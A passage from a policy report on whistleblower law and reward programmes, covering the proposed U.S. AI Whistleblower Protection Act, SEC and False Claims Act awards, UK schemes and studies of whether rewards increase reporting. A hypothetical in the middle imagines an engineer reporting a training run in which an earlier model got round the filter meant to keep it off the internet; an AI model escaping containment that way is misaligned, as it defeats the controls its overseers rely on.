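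It also gives employees more help in court. Once a worker shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that something else caused the harm. The worker may go public if the authorities take no suitable action within three months (six in some cases), or if the public is in imminent danger.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches, but not those who report dangers that are legal. This is less of a problem than it would be in the United States, because the AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. A reckless training run that is legal in California might therefore be a breach in the EU.

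National laws also differ, and some countries' penalties are weak, although the directive sets only a minimum and leaves each country free to do more. The bigger limitation for AI is that a researcher employed in San Francisco is unlikely to persuade a Californian court to apply Irish or French employment law, even though American developers also have staff in cities such as Dublin and Paris.

### When a company misleads its investors

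The Dodd-Frank Act protects an employee of a private AI developer who reports a securities violation to the SEC, because private companies can also defraud investors. An OpenAI researcher could use this protection if the company had lied to investors about a model's safety.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies to companies whose shares are publicly traded, and it also protects internal reports. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says that employees of listed companies with AI products may be able to use the Act if their report involves securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of an SEC rule. Google's and Meta's employees have long had this protection, and Anthropic's have it now that its shares are publicly traded.

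A listed company also has to tell investors much more about its business, in regular reports and risk warnings, and an employee may know that something in them is false. If Hannah's company went public and repeated the figure of 3 in 100 to investors, her complaint to her manager might become a protected report of fraud.

Courts and officials have sometimes read the Sarbanes-Oxley Act narrowly. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress closed that gap in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that the Act also protects employees of a listed company's contractors.

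Securities law is still a poor substitute for a safety law, because it is meant to protect investors. If a company tells investors that its models might cause a catastrophe, it does not deceive them by training a dangerous model.

### What the federal bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide, whatever their job. It would apply to any employer whose staff or contractors report on AI, so both a frontier developer and a hospital that used a faulty diagnostic system would have to obey it.

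The bill would protect two kinds of report, as long as the person reasonably believed what they reported. The first is a report of an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let somebody steal advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's defences against espionage sounds very much like one. The second is a report of an "AI violation", which includes any breach of federal law connected with AI and a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

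Under the bill, a person could report to a supervisor, to someone else at the company with authority to act, to a regulator or law enforcement agency, or to any member of Congress. The bill does not list journalists or outside evaluators. The employer could not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, harass or blacklist the person, even after they left. This would probably stop Hannah's old company from calling its rivals about her. But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person for their work, so a rival would probably still be free to reject her application.

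Somebody who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, within the 90 days the aviation law's procedure allows. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, as often happens in contested cases, they could go to federal court and ask for a jury. Legal 500 describes the bill as giving people six years to file a claim, but that limit applies only to lawsuits, which nobody could bring without first complaining to the department. An employee who read only about the six years could miss the 90-day deadline and lose their claim.

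A successful claimant would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, other damages and legal costs. Whether a court counts shares as pay could matter more than the doubling. Suppose a researcher earns a salary of $400,000, has another $1 million of shares vesting each year and is out of work for two years. Double back pay would be $1.6 million on the salary alone, or $5.6 million with the shares included, ignoring any change in the share price. Gitau and colleagues warn that the case law on unvested shares is unsettled, and want the bill to mention them.

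Under the bill, no contract could take away these rights or require private arbitration before someone sought relief. A non-disparagement agreement like OpenAI's could not stop a former employee from warning a senator, but it could still stop them from publishing the same warning on a blog, because the bill does not protect public statements.

### Objections to the bill

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to its wording on failing to respond appropriately. An employee might have to prove both that the danger was real and that the company handled it badly, while the company could claim that any response, even a superficial one, was appropriate. No other federal whistleblower law has this requirement, and they expect courts would need years to settle what it means.

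The phrase may serve a sensible purpose by giving a company the chance to fix a problem before an employee takes it to the government, but it suits internal reports very badly. The first person to notice a danger often tells a manager before the company has had any chance to respond, so the employee may not yet have a company failure to report. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues suggest, would solve this and leave "substantial and specific danger", which courts have interpreted for decades in federal employees' cases.

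They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws. Under the current draft, a researcher who told a federal agency that her employer had violated SB 53 would not be reporting an "AI violation" unless the conduct also broke federal law or involved a neglected danger. The bill also does not mention immigration status, although someone on a work visa who loses a job may have to leave the country.

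The bill contains no fine for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose a fine of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, which would be up to $200 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. They would also treat any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. They ask for temporary court orders like California's, although the aviation procedure would already let the Labor Department order a company to reinstate an employee while the case continued.

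The sponsors' public argument is more general than these objections. Jay Obernolte, a Republican co-sponsor in the House of Representatives, argues that people who identify threats need to be able to speak without fear as AI becomes part of the country's infrastructure, and his argument doesn't depend on the disputed phrase.

### What happens when this Congress ends

According to the U.S. Senate's record, Chuck Grassley introduced the bill with five other senators on 15 May 2025. The six are evenly split between Republicans and Democrats. The bill went to the committee that handles health, education and labour, which Grassley does not chair.

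In late September 2026 he tried and failed to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass both chambers before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors could still attach it to a larger bill in the last weeks. Otherwise they will have to reintroduce it, and the committees will start over. They could keep the same text, but it would be better to use the delay to fix its flaws.

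Anthropic has circulated a draft of a much wider bill on frontier AI. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would apply to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The summary lists whistleblower protection among the developers' duties but gives no details of whom the draft would protect or what they could recover. As written, the Grassley bill therefore offers employees much more definite protection.

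The two bills could work well together. Anthropic's draft would require developers to test models, publish safety plans and report major incidents, and under Grassley's bill an employee could report a breach of any of those duties. But the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting. If it overrode the duties in SB 53 without including strong protection for employees, Californian staff would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law to report breaches of the new federal rules.

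In December 2025 President Trump ordered the federal attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the San Francisco Public Press. California's general whistleblower law would probably survive such a challenge because it covers every industry. But it protects only reports of violations of the law, and if a court struck down SB 53, fewer AI company practices would be illegal.

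### One warning to three people

Suppose Elena maintains the software a Californian company uses to train its AI models. The next training run will reward a model for breaking into practice networks. Only a filter will separate the model from the internet, and Elena has seen an earlier model get round it. Neither the law nor the company's published framework forbids the run. She thinks an escaped model could do several hundred million dollars of damage, perhaps much more.

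She tells her manager. California's general law does not help, because she isn't reporting a violation. SB 53 would help only if maintaining the software made her responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, and if she had reasonable cause to fear more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If the company fires her that week, she might argue that the firing violated public policy. Judges have developed the law on such claims over time, and LawAI warns that their outcome is hard to predict.

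In New York or Illinois, she would probably have a good claim under the general law without meeting the billion-dollar threshold. In Paris, she could argue that the run breached the company's duty to reduce systemic risks. The federal bill would cover her whatever her job title, but the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond to anything.

The manager does nothing, so Elena writes to California's attorney general. SB 53 allows reports to him, but to be protected she still has to be a covered employee reporting a catastrophic risk. The federal bill would now fit her case much better, because the company had a chance to respond and ignored her.

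Her letter might also contain trade secrets. LawAI explains that federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A letter about a lawful training run does not meet that condition. If SB 53 covers her, the company may not punish her for the letter or use a contract to prevent it. Otherwise, she may be risking a lawsuit as well as her job, so she ought to talk to a lawyer before describing how the filter works.

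Finally, Elena contacts an outside evaluator that is testing the company's models. The evaluator may understand the danger better than anyone in the attorney general's office. But SB 53, the general laws of New York and Illinois, and the federal bill would not normally protect that conversation, because an evaluator is neither a government body nor one of her managers. In Europe she might defend it as a public disclosure, but only if she met the strict conditions for one. Her safest course is to tell the evaluator only what the company's own rules allow, so a company that wants honest audits needs rules that let employees speak freely to evaluators.

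The evaluator's staff have a similar problem if they relay her warning. SB 53 does not cover them because they do not work for the developer, and Gitau and colleagues think the federal bill would not protect them from the developer either. The developer could respond by ending their access to its models.

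## How do reward programmes work, and what do they pay?

Reward programmes sometimes pay whistleblowers far more than they lost. Congress considered the risk to whistleblowers' careers when it created the SEC's programme in 2010. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, quotes a Senate committee that recognised the risk of "career suicide" and wanted to reward people amply. But Congress tied awards to what the wrongdoer pays, not to what the whistleblower loses, so someone who gives up a large income to expose a small fraud will receive a small award.

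American programmes also cover only certain kinds of wrongdoing. In a 2024 speech, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks on New Corporate Whistleblower Awards*, Monaco called them a patchwork. For example, the SEC pays for reports about securities, and the tax authority pays for reports about tax.

### From tip to payment at the SEC

Suppose Priya works in the finance department of a listed company that makes hospital scanners. She finds that the company has recorded sales of scanners nobody ordered, which makes its profits look much higher than they are. She can report this to the SEC through its online portal. If she wants to stay anonymous, she has to hire a lawyer, who submits the tip and passes on any questions from investigators, but she must still tell the SEC who she is before it pays her.

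Priya has to come forward voluntarily, which means before the SEC or certain other authorities ask her about the matter. Her information must also be original, so she can't just repeat news reports. If she complained to her company first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, it will treat her as having reported on the date of her complaint. People who learn of a fraud through compliance or audit work face tighter rules, and many must wait 120 days before they can qualify.

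The SEC then decides whether to investigate. It may tell Priya very little for months or years, though she can help by explaining transactions or suggesting which documents to demand. If it wins or settles a case with sanctions of more than $1 million, it posts a notice on its website, and she has 90 days to apply for an award. She needs to watch for the notice because applying late can lose her the award. SEC staff make a preliminary decision, which she can contest before the commissioners issue a final order.

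An award is 10–30% of the money the SEC actually collects. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), one whistleblower identified witnesses and documents, helped staff understand complicated transactions and won an award, but received no money at the time because the SEC had not collected any. Someone who reports a fraud that has already ruined the company may therefore receive much less than 10–30% of the announced sanction.

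Within that range, the SEC pays more for information that was very important to the case, for continued help and for reports about ongoing harm. It can also pay more to someone who used the company's internal reporting system, although using it is optional. It pays less to people who took part in the wrongdoing, waited too long without good reason or interfered with an internal investigation. In 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement in the wrongdoing. Its rules also allow it to consider unusual hardship caused by reporting, but hardship cannot raise an award above 30%.

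In small cases, where the SEC expects that a 30% award would not exceed $5 million, it normally pays the full 30% unless the whistleblower gave only limited help or their conduct counts against them. A $16 million sanction would therefore probably bring Priya $4.8 million if the SEC collected it all. At $20 million the rule would not apply, and her award could be anything from $2 million to $6 million. A larger sanction can thus bring a smaller award, although the SEC is not allowed to reduce the percentage just because the sum is large.

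### What the SEC pays

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. The agency granted more than $60 million to 48 people and refused awards to 275, so about one decision in seven favoured the applicant.

The odds are much worse for someone who is only considering a tip, because most tips never lead to a case in which anyone can apply for an award. Excluding tips from the two prolific senders, the SEC granted about one award for every 300 tips it received. This comparison is rough, because the people it paid in 2025 had sent their tips in earlier years and one person can send several. Many tips are also far weaker than an insider's evidence of fraud.

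The total changes a great deal from year to year:

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Recipients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.25 million |
| 2026, to 10 August | $88 million | 25, plus two whose awards the SEC did not disclose | $3.5 million |

These figures come from Wang. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) confirms those for 2024, when the total was the third highest in the programme's history.

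The averages are a poor guide to what a typical recipient gets. In May 2023 the SEC made one award of nearly $279 million, almost half of that year's total. Without it, the average for 2023 falls from $8.8 million to $4.8 million. In 2026 three people received $50 million, $20 million and $7 million. The other 22 received about $11 million in total, an average of $500,000 each.

The average for 2026 was about $3.5 million, nearly three times the average for 2025, although Wang calls it a historic low in the headline. It is very low only without the three largest awards, and a fair comparison would then leave out the largest awards of earlier years too. But Wang is right about the typical award. Fourteen of the 25 people received less than $500,000, so the median is below that figure even with the three largest awards included.

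Bullock and Arnold put total awards at more than $2.2 billion for over 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025, or about $5 million each. Again, this average is a poor guide to the likely payment for someone deciding whether to risk a career.

Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for whistleblowers who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, blames the SEC for the smaller awards and accuses it of rejecting claims on overly technical grounds. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided between October and December 2025. A government shutdown closed the SEC for nearly half of that period, which may have delayed some successful claims but does not explain the rejections. However, the SEC cannot grant a large award without first collecting a large sanction, so the awards may be smaller simply because the cases were.

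The SEC's 2025 report gives no average waiting time, but its accounts show that payment can come well after the decision. The SEC paid whistleblowers $170 million that year, almost three times what it granted, mostly to settle awards from earlier years. A shortage of money is not the cause, since the fund that pays the awards, which is financed by sanctions, held $319 million at the end of the year. An investigation alone often takes about two years, and the claim begins only after the case ends. Priya would be wise to assume that four or five years could pass between her tip and any payment.

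### Suing on the government's behalf

Suppose Priya's company also billed veterans' hospitals for scanners it never delivered. It has defrauded the government, so she can bring a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act. Congress passed the Act in 1863 against contractors who cheated the Union army. The government has recovered more than $85 billion under the Act since 1986, when Congress made such suits more attractive (Baker 2026, *The Joker's Wild*).

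At the SEC, Priya supplies information and the agency decides whether to bring a case, but under the False Claims Act she starts the case herself. Her lawyer files a complaint under seal and gives the Justice Department her evidence. The department has 60 days to investigate, but judges often extend this by years. The secrecy lets investigators work without alerting the company, but Priya may spend those years working beside people she has accused, without being free to tell anyone about the suit.

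The department then chooses whether to join. If it does, it takes over the main work of the case, and Priya normally receives 15–25% of what the government recovers. If it declines, she can carry on alone for 25–30%. The share is higher because the risk is greater. Her lawyers must pay for the whole case, and the department's refusal may be a sign that the evidence is weak. *DOJ's New Division for National Fraud Enforcement*, a law firm's article, mentions only the maximum of 30%, which few whistleblowers reach. The government can also ask the court to dismiss the suit.

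A company that loses the case must pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If the undelivered scanners cost the hospitals $4 million, the tripled loss would be $12 million. Priya would receive $1.8–3 million if the government joined, or $3–3.6 million if she won without it. Most successful cases end in a settlement for less. The Act forbids retaliation and provides for double back pay, so she could also claim compensation for losing her job.

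A qui tam suit offers much less anonymity than a tip to the SEC. When the judge lifts the seal, the complaint usually becomes public with the whistleblower's name on it. Waiting to sue is also risky, because normally only the first person to sue over a fraud can receive a share. Priya may get nothing if a colleague files a week before she does.

Some judges doubt that the Constitution allows these suits. Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor in Florida, accused her employer and several other companies of exaggerating how ill their patients were in order to collect more from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. The government declined to join. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the case. She reasoned that someone who sues on behalf of the United States exercises the power of a federal officer, and that nobody had appointed Zafirov in the way the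 Constitution requires.

Zafirov and the Justice Department appealed, and a federal appeals court heard arguments in December 2025. History supports their case, since the first Congress passed laws allowing similar suits soon after the Constitution took effect. A qui tam whistleblower also holds no permanent post and draws no government salary. Several appeals courts had already rejected constitutional challenges to the Act. The companies reply that an old practice can still be unconstitutional. Three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in whether these suits are constitutional.

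If higher courts adopt Mizelle's view, whistleblowers whose cases the government declines would suffer most, because nobody else could bring them. The SEC's programme would be much safer, since the agency brings every case itself and the whistleblower only receives payment afterwards.

### An engineer at Hyundai

Rewards for safety reports are much rarer than rewards for exposing fraud. The clearest American example is the vehicle safety programme Congress created in 2015. It covers employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships who report a defect likely to cause death or serious injury, or a failure to tell the authorities about such a defect. As at the SEC, an award is 10–30% of the sanction collected, and the sanction must exceed $1 million.

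The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration granted its first award in November 2021, paying more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a South Korean engineer who had worked at Hyundai for over two decades. In 2016 he told the agency that the company was doing too little about faulty engines, which could fail or catch fire.

The regulator announced penalties of $210 million against Hyundai and its affiliate Kia in November 2020, but the companies had to pay only $81 million in cash. Most of the rest was either payable only if they broke the agreement or had to be spent on improving safety. Kim received $24.3 million, which was the maximum 30% of the cash but less than 12% of the announced penalties.

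Hyundai dismissed Kim in November 2016, months after he went to the regulator, and accused him of leaking trade secrets. He received the award five years later. It was almost certainly far more than he would have earned at Hyundai in that time, but he could not have known in 2016 that he would get it. The regulator did not finish writing the programme's rules until December 2024.

The programme also puts more pressure on people to complain internally than the SEC does. If a carmaker has an internal reporting system that protects employees from retaliation, the regulator can refuse an award to someone who did not use it. People who reasonably expected retaliation or believed that the company already knew about the problem are exempt. Internal reporting gives a carmaker the chance to recall a dangerous car quickly, but also makes it easier for the company to work out who later told the regulator.

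### Half the fine for a ship's engineer

A law against pollution from ships can be even more generous. Oily water collects at the bottom of a ship, and international rules require the crew to filter it before pumping it into the sea and to keep a record. Filtering takes time and money, so some engineers fit a hidden pipe that bypasses the filter and then falsify the records.

American prosecutors usually cannot charge a foreign ship for what it dumped on the high seas, but an officer who shows the Coast Guard a false record book in an American port commits a crime in the United States. A junior engineer who has photographed a hidden discharge pipe can provide evidence that an inspector would struggle to find. The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships allows the court to give up to half of a fine under the Act to people whose information led to the conviction, and no minimum fine applies.

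Judges sometimes award far less than half the fine. In 2017 a judge ordered Princess Cruise Lines to pay $40 million over illegal dumping and false records, and gave $1 million to the British engineer who first reported it. In 2007, twelve crew members received $437,500 each in a case against the tanker company Overseas Shipholding Group.

Prosecutors who ask for such awards often tell the judge that the crew may never find work at sea again. For someone earning $20,000 a year, $437,500 is nearly 22 years' pay, so an award can replace most of a career's earnings even if no shipping company will hire them. The same sum would replace only a small part of a well-paid American engineer's future earnings. Crew members may also have to stay in the United States as witnesses for months before they are paid, while the case continues.

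### Why most safety laws pay nothing

The aviation and nuclear laws that protect whistleblowers from retaliation do not offer them awards, and neither does the general law on workplace safety. An agency cannot decide on its own to share the fines it collects, because they normally go to the Treasury and Congress has to authorise any other use.

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which prosecutes companies for fixing prices, began offering rewards to whistleblowers in July 2025. According to Mondaq's *An Unusual Partnership*, the division has no mechanism of its own to pay them, so it relies on the Postal Service's power to reward people who report offences that affect the mail. A whistleblower must explain how the price-fixing harmed the Postal Service, although a very small effect may be enough. NAVEX's *Analyzing The U.S. Department Of Justice's New Whistleblower Rewards Programs*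 (2025) gives the usual award as 15–30% of a criminal fine or other recovery of at least $1 million. Few safety agencies could use another agency's powers to pay rewards as easily.

Many safety fines are also too small to fund a worthwhile award. In 2025 OSHA could fine an employer at most $16,550 for a serious violation. Even 30% of that is less than $5,000, which would not tempt many people to risk their jobs. When Congress created the vehicle-safety programme, it also raised the maximum penalty for a related series of violations from $35 million to $105 million, so a percentage of the fine could be large enough to matter to a whistleblower.

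Reports of fraud are easier to reward because fraud leaves money to recover. If a whistleblower helps the government get back $12 million, it can pay her $3 million and keep $9 million. A mechanic who stops an airline from flying a damaged aircraft may save hundreds of lives, but preventing a crash doesn't bring in any money to fund a reward.

Some laws offer small fixed sums instead. The Clean Air Act allows the Environmental Protection Agency to pay up to $10,000 for information that leads to a conviction or a civil penalty. This may cover a lawyer's first few bills, but it is not meant to make up for a lost career.

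### The Justice Department's quick payments

The Justice Department is now trying smaller, faster awards. On 1 October 2026 Colin McDonald, head of its new National Fraud Enforcement Division, issued Directive 26-12, a memorandum on how the division should pursue companies. According to the Justice Department (2026), the directive told the division's leaders to design policies that encourage whistleblowers to bring credible information about fraud, and to be as open as possible about those policies. National Law Review's *Justice Department Issues Memorandum Outlining Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* lists the directive's priorities as fraud in health care, government contracts, taxes and trade.

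Nineteen days later the department announced the programme that pays awards of $10,000 to $30,000, officially called the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program. It covers health care offences and fraud against programmes run by eight departments and agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs. Priya could therefore apply for an award over the scanners that never reached the veterans' hospitals. She would have to provide original information in writing and cooperate fully, according to the Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026).

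The department calls this an "up-front award", but Priya would still have to wait for prosecutors to investigate and bring charges. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Developments In DOJ Whistleblower Policies And HHS Disclosures* (2026), the department pays nothing while the charges remain under seal. But she would not have to wait for a trial, an appeal or the collection of a fine, and she could still receive a larger award from another programme later.

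The directive calls for incentives that extend to people who took part in a fraud, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Announces New Directive Centralizing Corporate Enforcement*, but the programme excludes anyone who actively participated. A second directive, issued on 7 October, may explain the difference. It tells prosecutors to consider whether a cooperating offender told them about crimes they did not already know about. The department seems to be offering participants a chance of lighter treatment and reserving the money for others.

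Lawyers on both sides have criticised the programme. Benesch's *Cash At Indictment* (2026), written for companies, objects that the government will pay for accusations that no court has tested. A grand jury, which approves serious federal charges, hears only the prosecution's case. But prosecutors have reasons to avoid charges they cannot prove, and anyone who lies to them risks prosecution. An award of $30,000 also gives people less reason to exaggerate than a share of a $100 million sanction, although the larger award is paid only if the government wins or settles.

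Baker complains that the programme largely repeats what others offer. The department's Criminal Division already rewards reports of corporate crime, including health care fraud, that lead to the forfeiture of more than $1 million. He thinks prosecutors should concentrate on large frauds anyway, so a programme without that threshold adds little.

He may be underestimating how useful the new programme is to someone who knows about a small fraud, or a large one in which the money has disappeared. The programme has no minimum loss, and Benesch reports that it even covers schemes that failed. It also doesn't depend on sanctions, because the Treasury is providing $25 million, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Fraud Division Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program*. If all of that went on awards, it would pay for 833 awards at the highest rate. A government can evidently reward a warning made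 before any money is lost, as long as somebody has committed a crime.

A whistleblower has little protection if the Justice Department refuses to pay. Congress directed the SEC to pay people who qualify, and they can challenge a refusal in court. The Justice Department pays at its sole discretion, and its terms rule out any appeal. It could reject Priya's application even after she had cooperated for two years. Even if it paid her $30,000, that might cover only a few months of her salary.

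### Rewards in Britain

British authorities have traditionally paid informants modest sums at their own discretion. The tax authority, HMRC, moved closer to the American model in November 2025. It now offers informants 15–30% of the extra tax it collects because of their tip, excluding penalties and interest, if that tax comes to at least £1.5 million. Someone whose tip brings in £2 million could receive between £300,000 and £600,000.

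HMRC still decides whether to pay, so its percentages are less secure than the SEC's. It also excludes people who planned the tax evasion and civil servants who learned about it through their work. It is too early to know how generous HMRC will be under the new scheme. Under its older arrangements, it paid informants less than £1 million in total in the 2023–24 tax year.

The Competition and Markets Authority offers up to £250,000 for information about cartels, in which companies secretly fix prices or share out customers. It considers how useful the information was, how much harm the cartel did and what effort and risk the informant took on. The attention to risk is unusual, because most American programmes start from the size of the sanction. The maximum reward doesn't rise with the size of the case, so if the authority fined a cartel £100 million, the informant could receive at most 0.25%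 of the fine, whereas the SEC would have to pay at least 10% of a sanction of that size.

The table compares these British schemes with the main American ones.

| Programme | Violation | Share or sum | Minimum | Anonymity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Breaches of securities law | 10–30% of the sanction collected | Sanctions above $1 million | Anonymous tip through a lawyer; SEC learns the name before paying | Often several years |
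| False Claims Act | Fraud on the government | 15–25% if the government joins, 25–30% if not | None | Secret at first; name usually becomes public | 4.9 years on average in the drug-industry cases |
| US vehicle safety | Serious defects and failures to report them | 10–30% of the sanction collected | Sanctions above $1 million | Regulator keeps the name confidential | About five years for Kim |
| US ship pollution | Illegal dumping and false records | Up to half the fine | None | Weak, because crew members often give evidence | Usually until sentencing |
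| Justice Department fraud tips | Health care fraud and fraud on certain public programmes | $10,000–30,000 | No minimum loss | Limited by the duty to cooperate fully | Until prosecutors unseal charges |
| UK tax | Serious tax avoidance and evasion | 15–30% of the extra tax collected | £1.5 million of tax | HMRC keeps the name confidential | Until HMRC collects the tax |
| UK cartels | Price-fixing and similar agreements | Up to £250,000 | None | Authority tries to protect the name | At the authority's discretion |

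Whistleblowers also keep less than the sums in the table. Lawyers working on contingency commonly take a third or more of an award, and the US government taxes the rest as income. If Priya had received $3 million, her lawyer might have taken $1 million and federal tax roughly $700,000, leaving her about $1.3 million.

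## Do rewards bring more and better reports, and do they discredit those who claim them?

The number of tips a reward programme receives doesn't show how many people would have reported without a reward. To measure the effect of money, researchers need cases where the reward changes but little else does. American judges have occasionally created such cases unintentionally, and economists have created others in laboratory experiments.

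### Three rulings that made suing more rewarding

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses three federal appeals court rulings to study 5,138 qui tam suits, which whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. An appeals court binds only the district courts in its own circuit, so a ruling can make these suits more valuable in Illinois without affecting those in Florida.

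Three appeals court rulings raised the possible award for whistleblowers. In 1994 the court for the western states ruled that the Justice Department could not block a settlement in a case it had declined to join. This left whistleblowers freer to offer a broad release from further claims, for which a company might pay more. In 2002 another court let whistleblowers recover more than the damages alleged in their first complaint. In 2007 a third, based in Chicago, upheld penalties far larger than the government's losses.

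The economists compared the change in each affected district with the change elsewhere. After a ruling, the affected districts received 6.9% more suits. The average district receives only 2.88 suits a year, so the increase is about one extra suit per district every five years.

The extra suits do not seem to have been weaker. In the affected districts, the Justice Department investigated for 36.5% longer before deciding whether to join a suit, about five months more than the average of 409 days. The share of suits it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%. These are probably percentage points, which would mean the settlement rate rose from about 18.5% to 21.5%. If larger awards had mainly attracted hopeless claims, both shares should have fallen.

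Dey and colleagues tested several other explanations. Whistleblowers can sometimes choose where to sue, but the number of suits filed in other courts did not fall, which suggests that they were not simply moving their suits to the more generous courts. Suits that the Justice Department brought without a whistleblower changed much less, which is evidence against the department having become keener on these cases for its own reasons. The main weakness is that the results depend on three rulings. An unrelated local event, such as a large investigation of Chicago hospitals, would be hard to distinguish from the effect of the 2007 decision.

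These rulings also increased an existing reward rather than introducing one, so Dyck and colleagues' small comparison of health care with other industries is more relevant to a new programme.

Rewards could be worth paying even if few people claimed them, as long as they deterred companies from misconduct. In research described by Chicago Booth, Lee estimates that a company's probability of accounting fraud falls by 7% when it becomes subject to a state version of the False Claims Act. Lee found a similar fall for companies under the SEC's programme, but that programme introduced rewards and stronger protection together, so we can't tell from the second estimate which of them deterred fraud.

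### What became of the people who sued

Dey and colleagues also looked at what happened to the whistleblowers. In court papers, 897 employees said they had told their company before they sued. By their account, the company ignored the problem in 60% of cases and opened an investigation in only 6%. Companies dismissed 37% of the employees, and another 7% resigned. About a fifth described no retaliation. These are claims made in lawsuits, but the dismissal rate is only a little higher than the quarter or third that the more reliable surveys suggest.

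The economists then found 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site. They had spent an average of 1.1 years between jobs. The next job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed and the rest gave too little detail. About eight years after the lawsuit, 58% had a job at least as good as the one they had lost, and 42% worked in a different industry. These outcomes are much better than those in the drug cases, but they may overstate how well whistleblowers do, because someone whose career has collapsed has less reason to keep an online profile up to date. Senior managers did worse, with none moving straight to an equally good job, though there were only six of them.

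For 86 of these people, the economists found a colleague of similar age who had done a similar job and had not sued. Most research on whistleblowers lacks a comparison like this. After the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' income was 7.3–8.6% lower than it would otherwise have been, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year. They were no more likely to go bankrupt, divorce or commit an offence, although public records could not show whether they became depressed.

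The true average loss of income could easily be several times larger than Dey and colleagues' figure, because they had no access to salaries and used the median income of each person's neighbourhood instead. Someone who lost a third of her pay but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. Kenny and colleagues asked whistleblowers directly and found a yearly loss several times larger than Dey's figure, though only among people who had left their role.

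Dey and colleagues compared the loss with an expected award of $140,000. They calculated the award by multiplying the 18.5% chance of a settlement by the average settlement of $3.8 million and the whistleblower's typical share of 20%. That award would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years.

But hardly anyone receives the expected award. More than four in five of these whistleblowers would get nothing, and the others would get $760,000 on average, before lawyers' fees and tax, about four years after filing. The expected award also depends heavily on the settlement figure. Elsewhere in the paper, about a quarter of employees' suits settle for an average of roughly $15 million, which would make the expected award about $750,000. On either figure, ordinary employees who sue may gain on average, but most bear the loss and receive no award. Dey and colleagues doubt that the expected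 sum is large enough to tempt senior managers, who have more to lose.

### When dismissal costs less

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied what happens when whistleblowers stand to lose less, rather than when they are offered a reward. They compared large increases in American unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from being out of work, with the number of safety complaints that employees made to the regulator about individual workplaces. When benefits rose, so did complaints. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints were not all unfounded. The effect appeared mainly in companies where retaliation was more likely, judging by poor relations with employees, weak internal controls and weak monitoring.

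An invented example shows how little this could change the loss. A warehouse worker earns $800 a week and expects to spend 20 weeks looking for a job if she is fired. She would lose $11,000 with benefits of $250 a week, and $9,000 with benefits of $350. If she thinks a complaint carries a one-in-four risk of dismissal, the increase in benefits lowers the expected cost of complaining from $2,750 to $2,250. That would not change most people's minds, but it might persuade a few who were already close to complaining.

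A seminar version of the research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law which completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the changes that were observed, since no increase in benefits came close to fully making up for a lost job.

The unemployment study is more relevant to compensating people for career losses than any study of rewards. Unlike a reward, unemployment benefit goes to people who lose their jobs whether or not the regulator fines the employer, and it leaves them no better off than colleagues who kept quiet and stayed. It still led to more reports and better enforcement. This suggests a government could encourage people to come forward by covering their losses, even where fines are too small to fund rewards, as in workplace safety.

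*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) points in the same direction, but is about legal protection rather than money. The result stated in its title is an improvement in safety, which matters more than the number of complaints.

Neither kind of help resembles what an AI researcher would need. Unemployment benefit replaces part of a wage for some months, but it doesn't prevent blacklisting or replace lost unvested shares. The workers in the study also complained about hazards that inspectors know how to recognise. People in AI would probably also respond to having less to lose, but the figure of 36.9% may not apply to them.

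### Experiments with small sums

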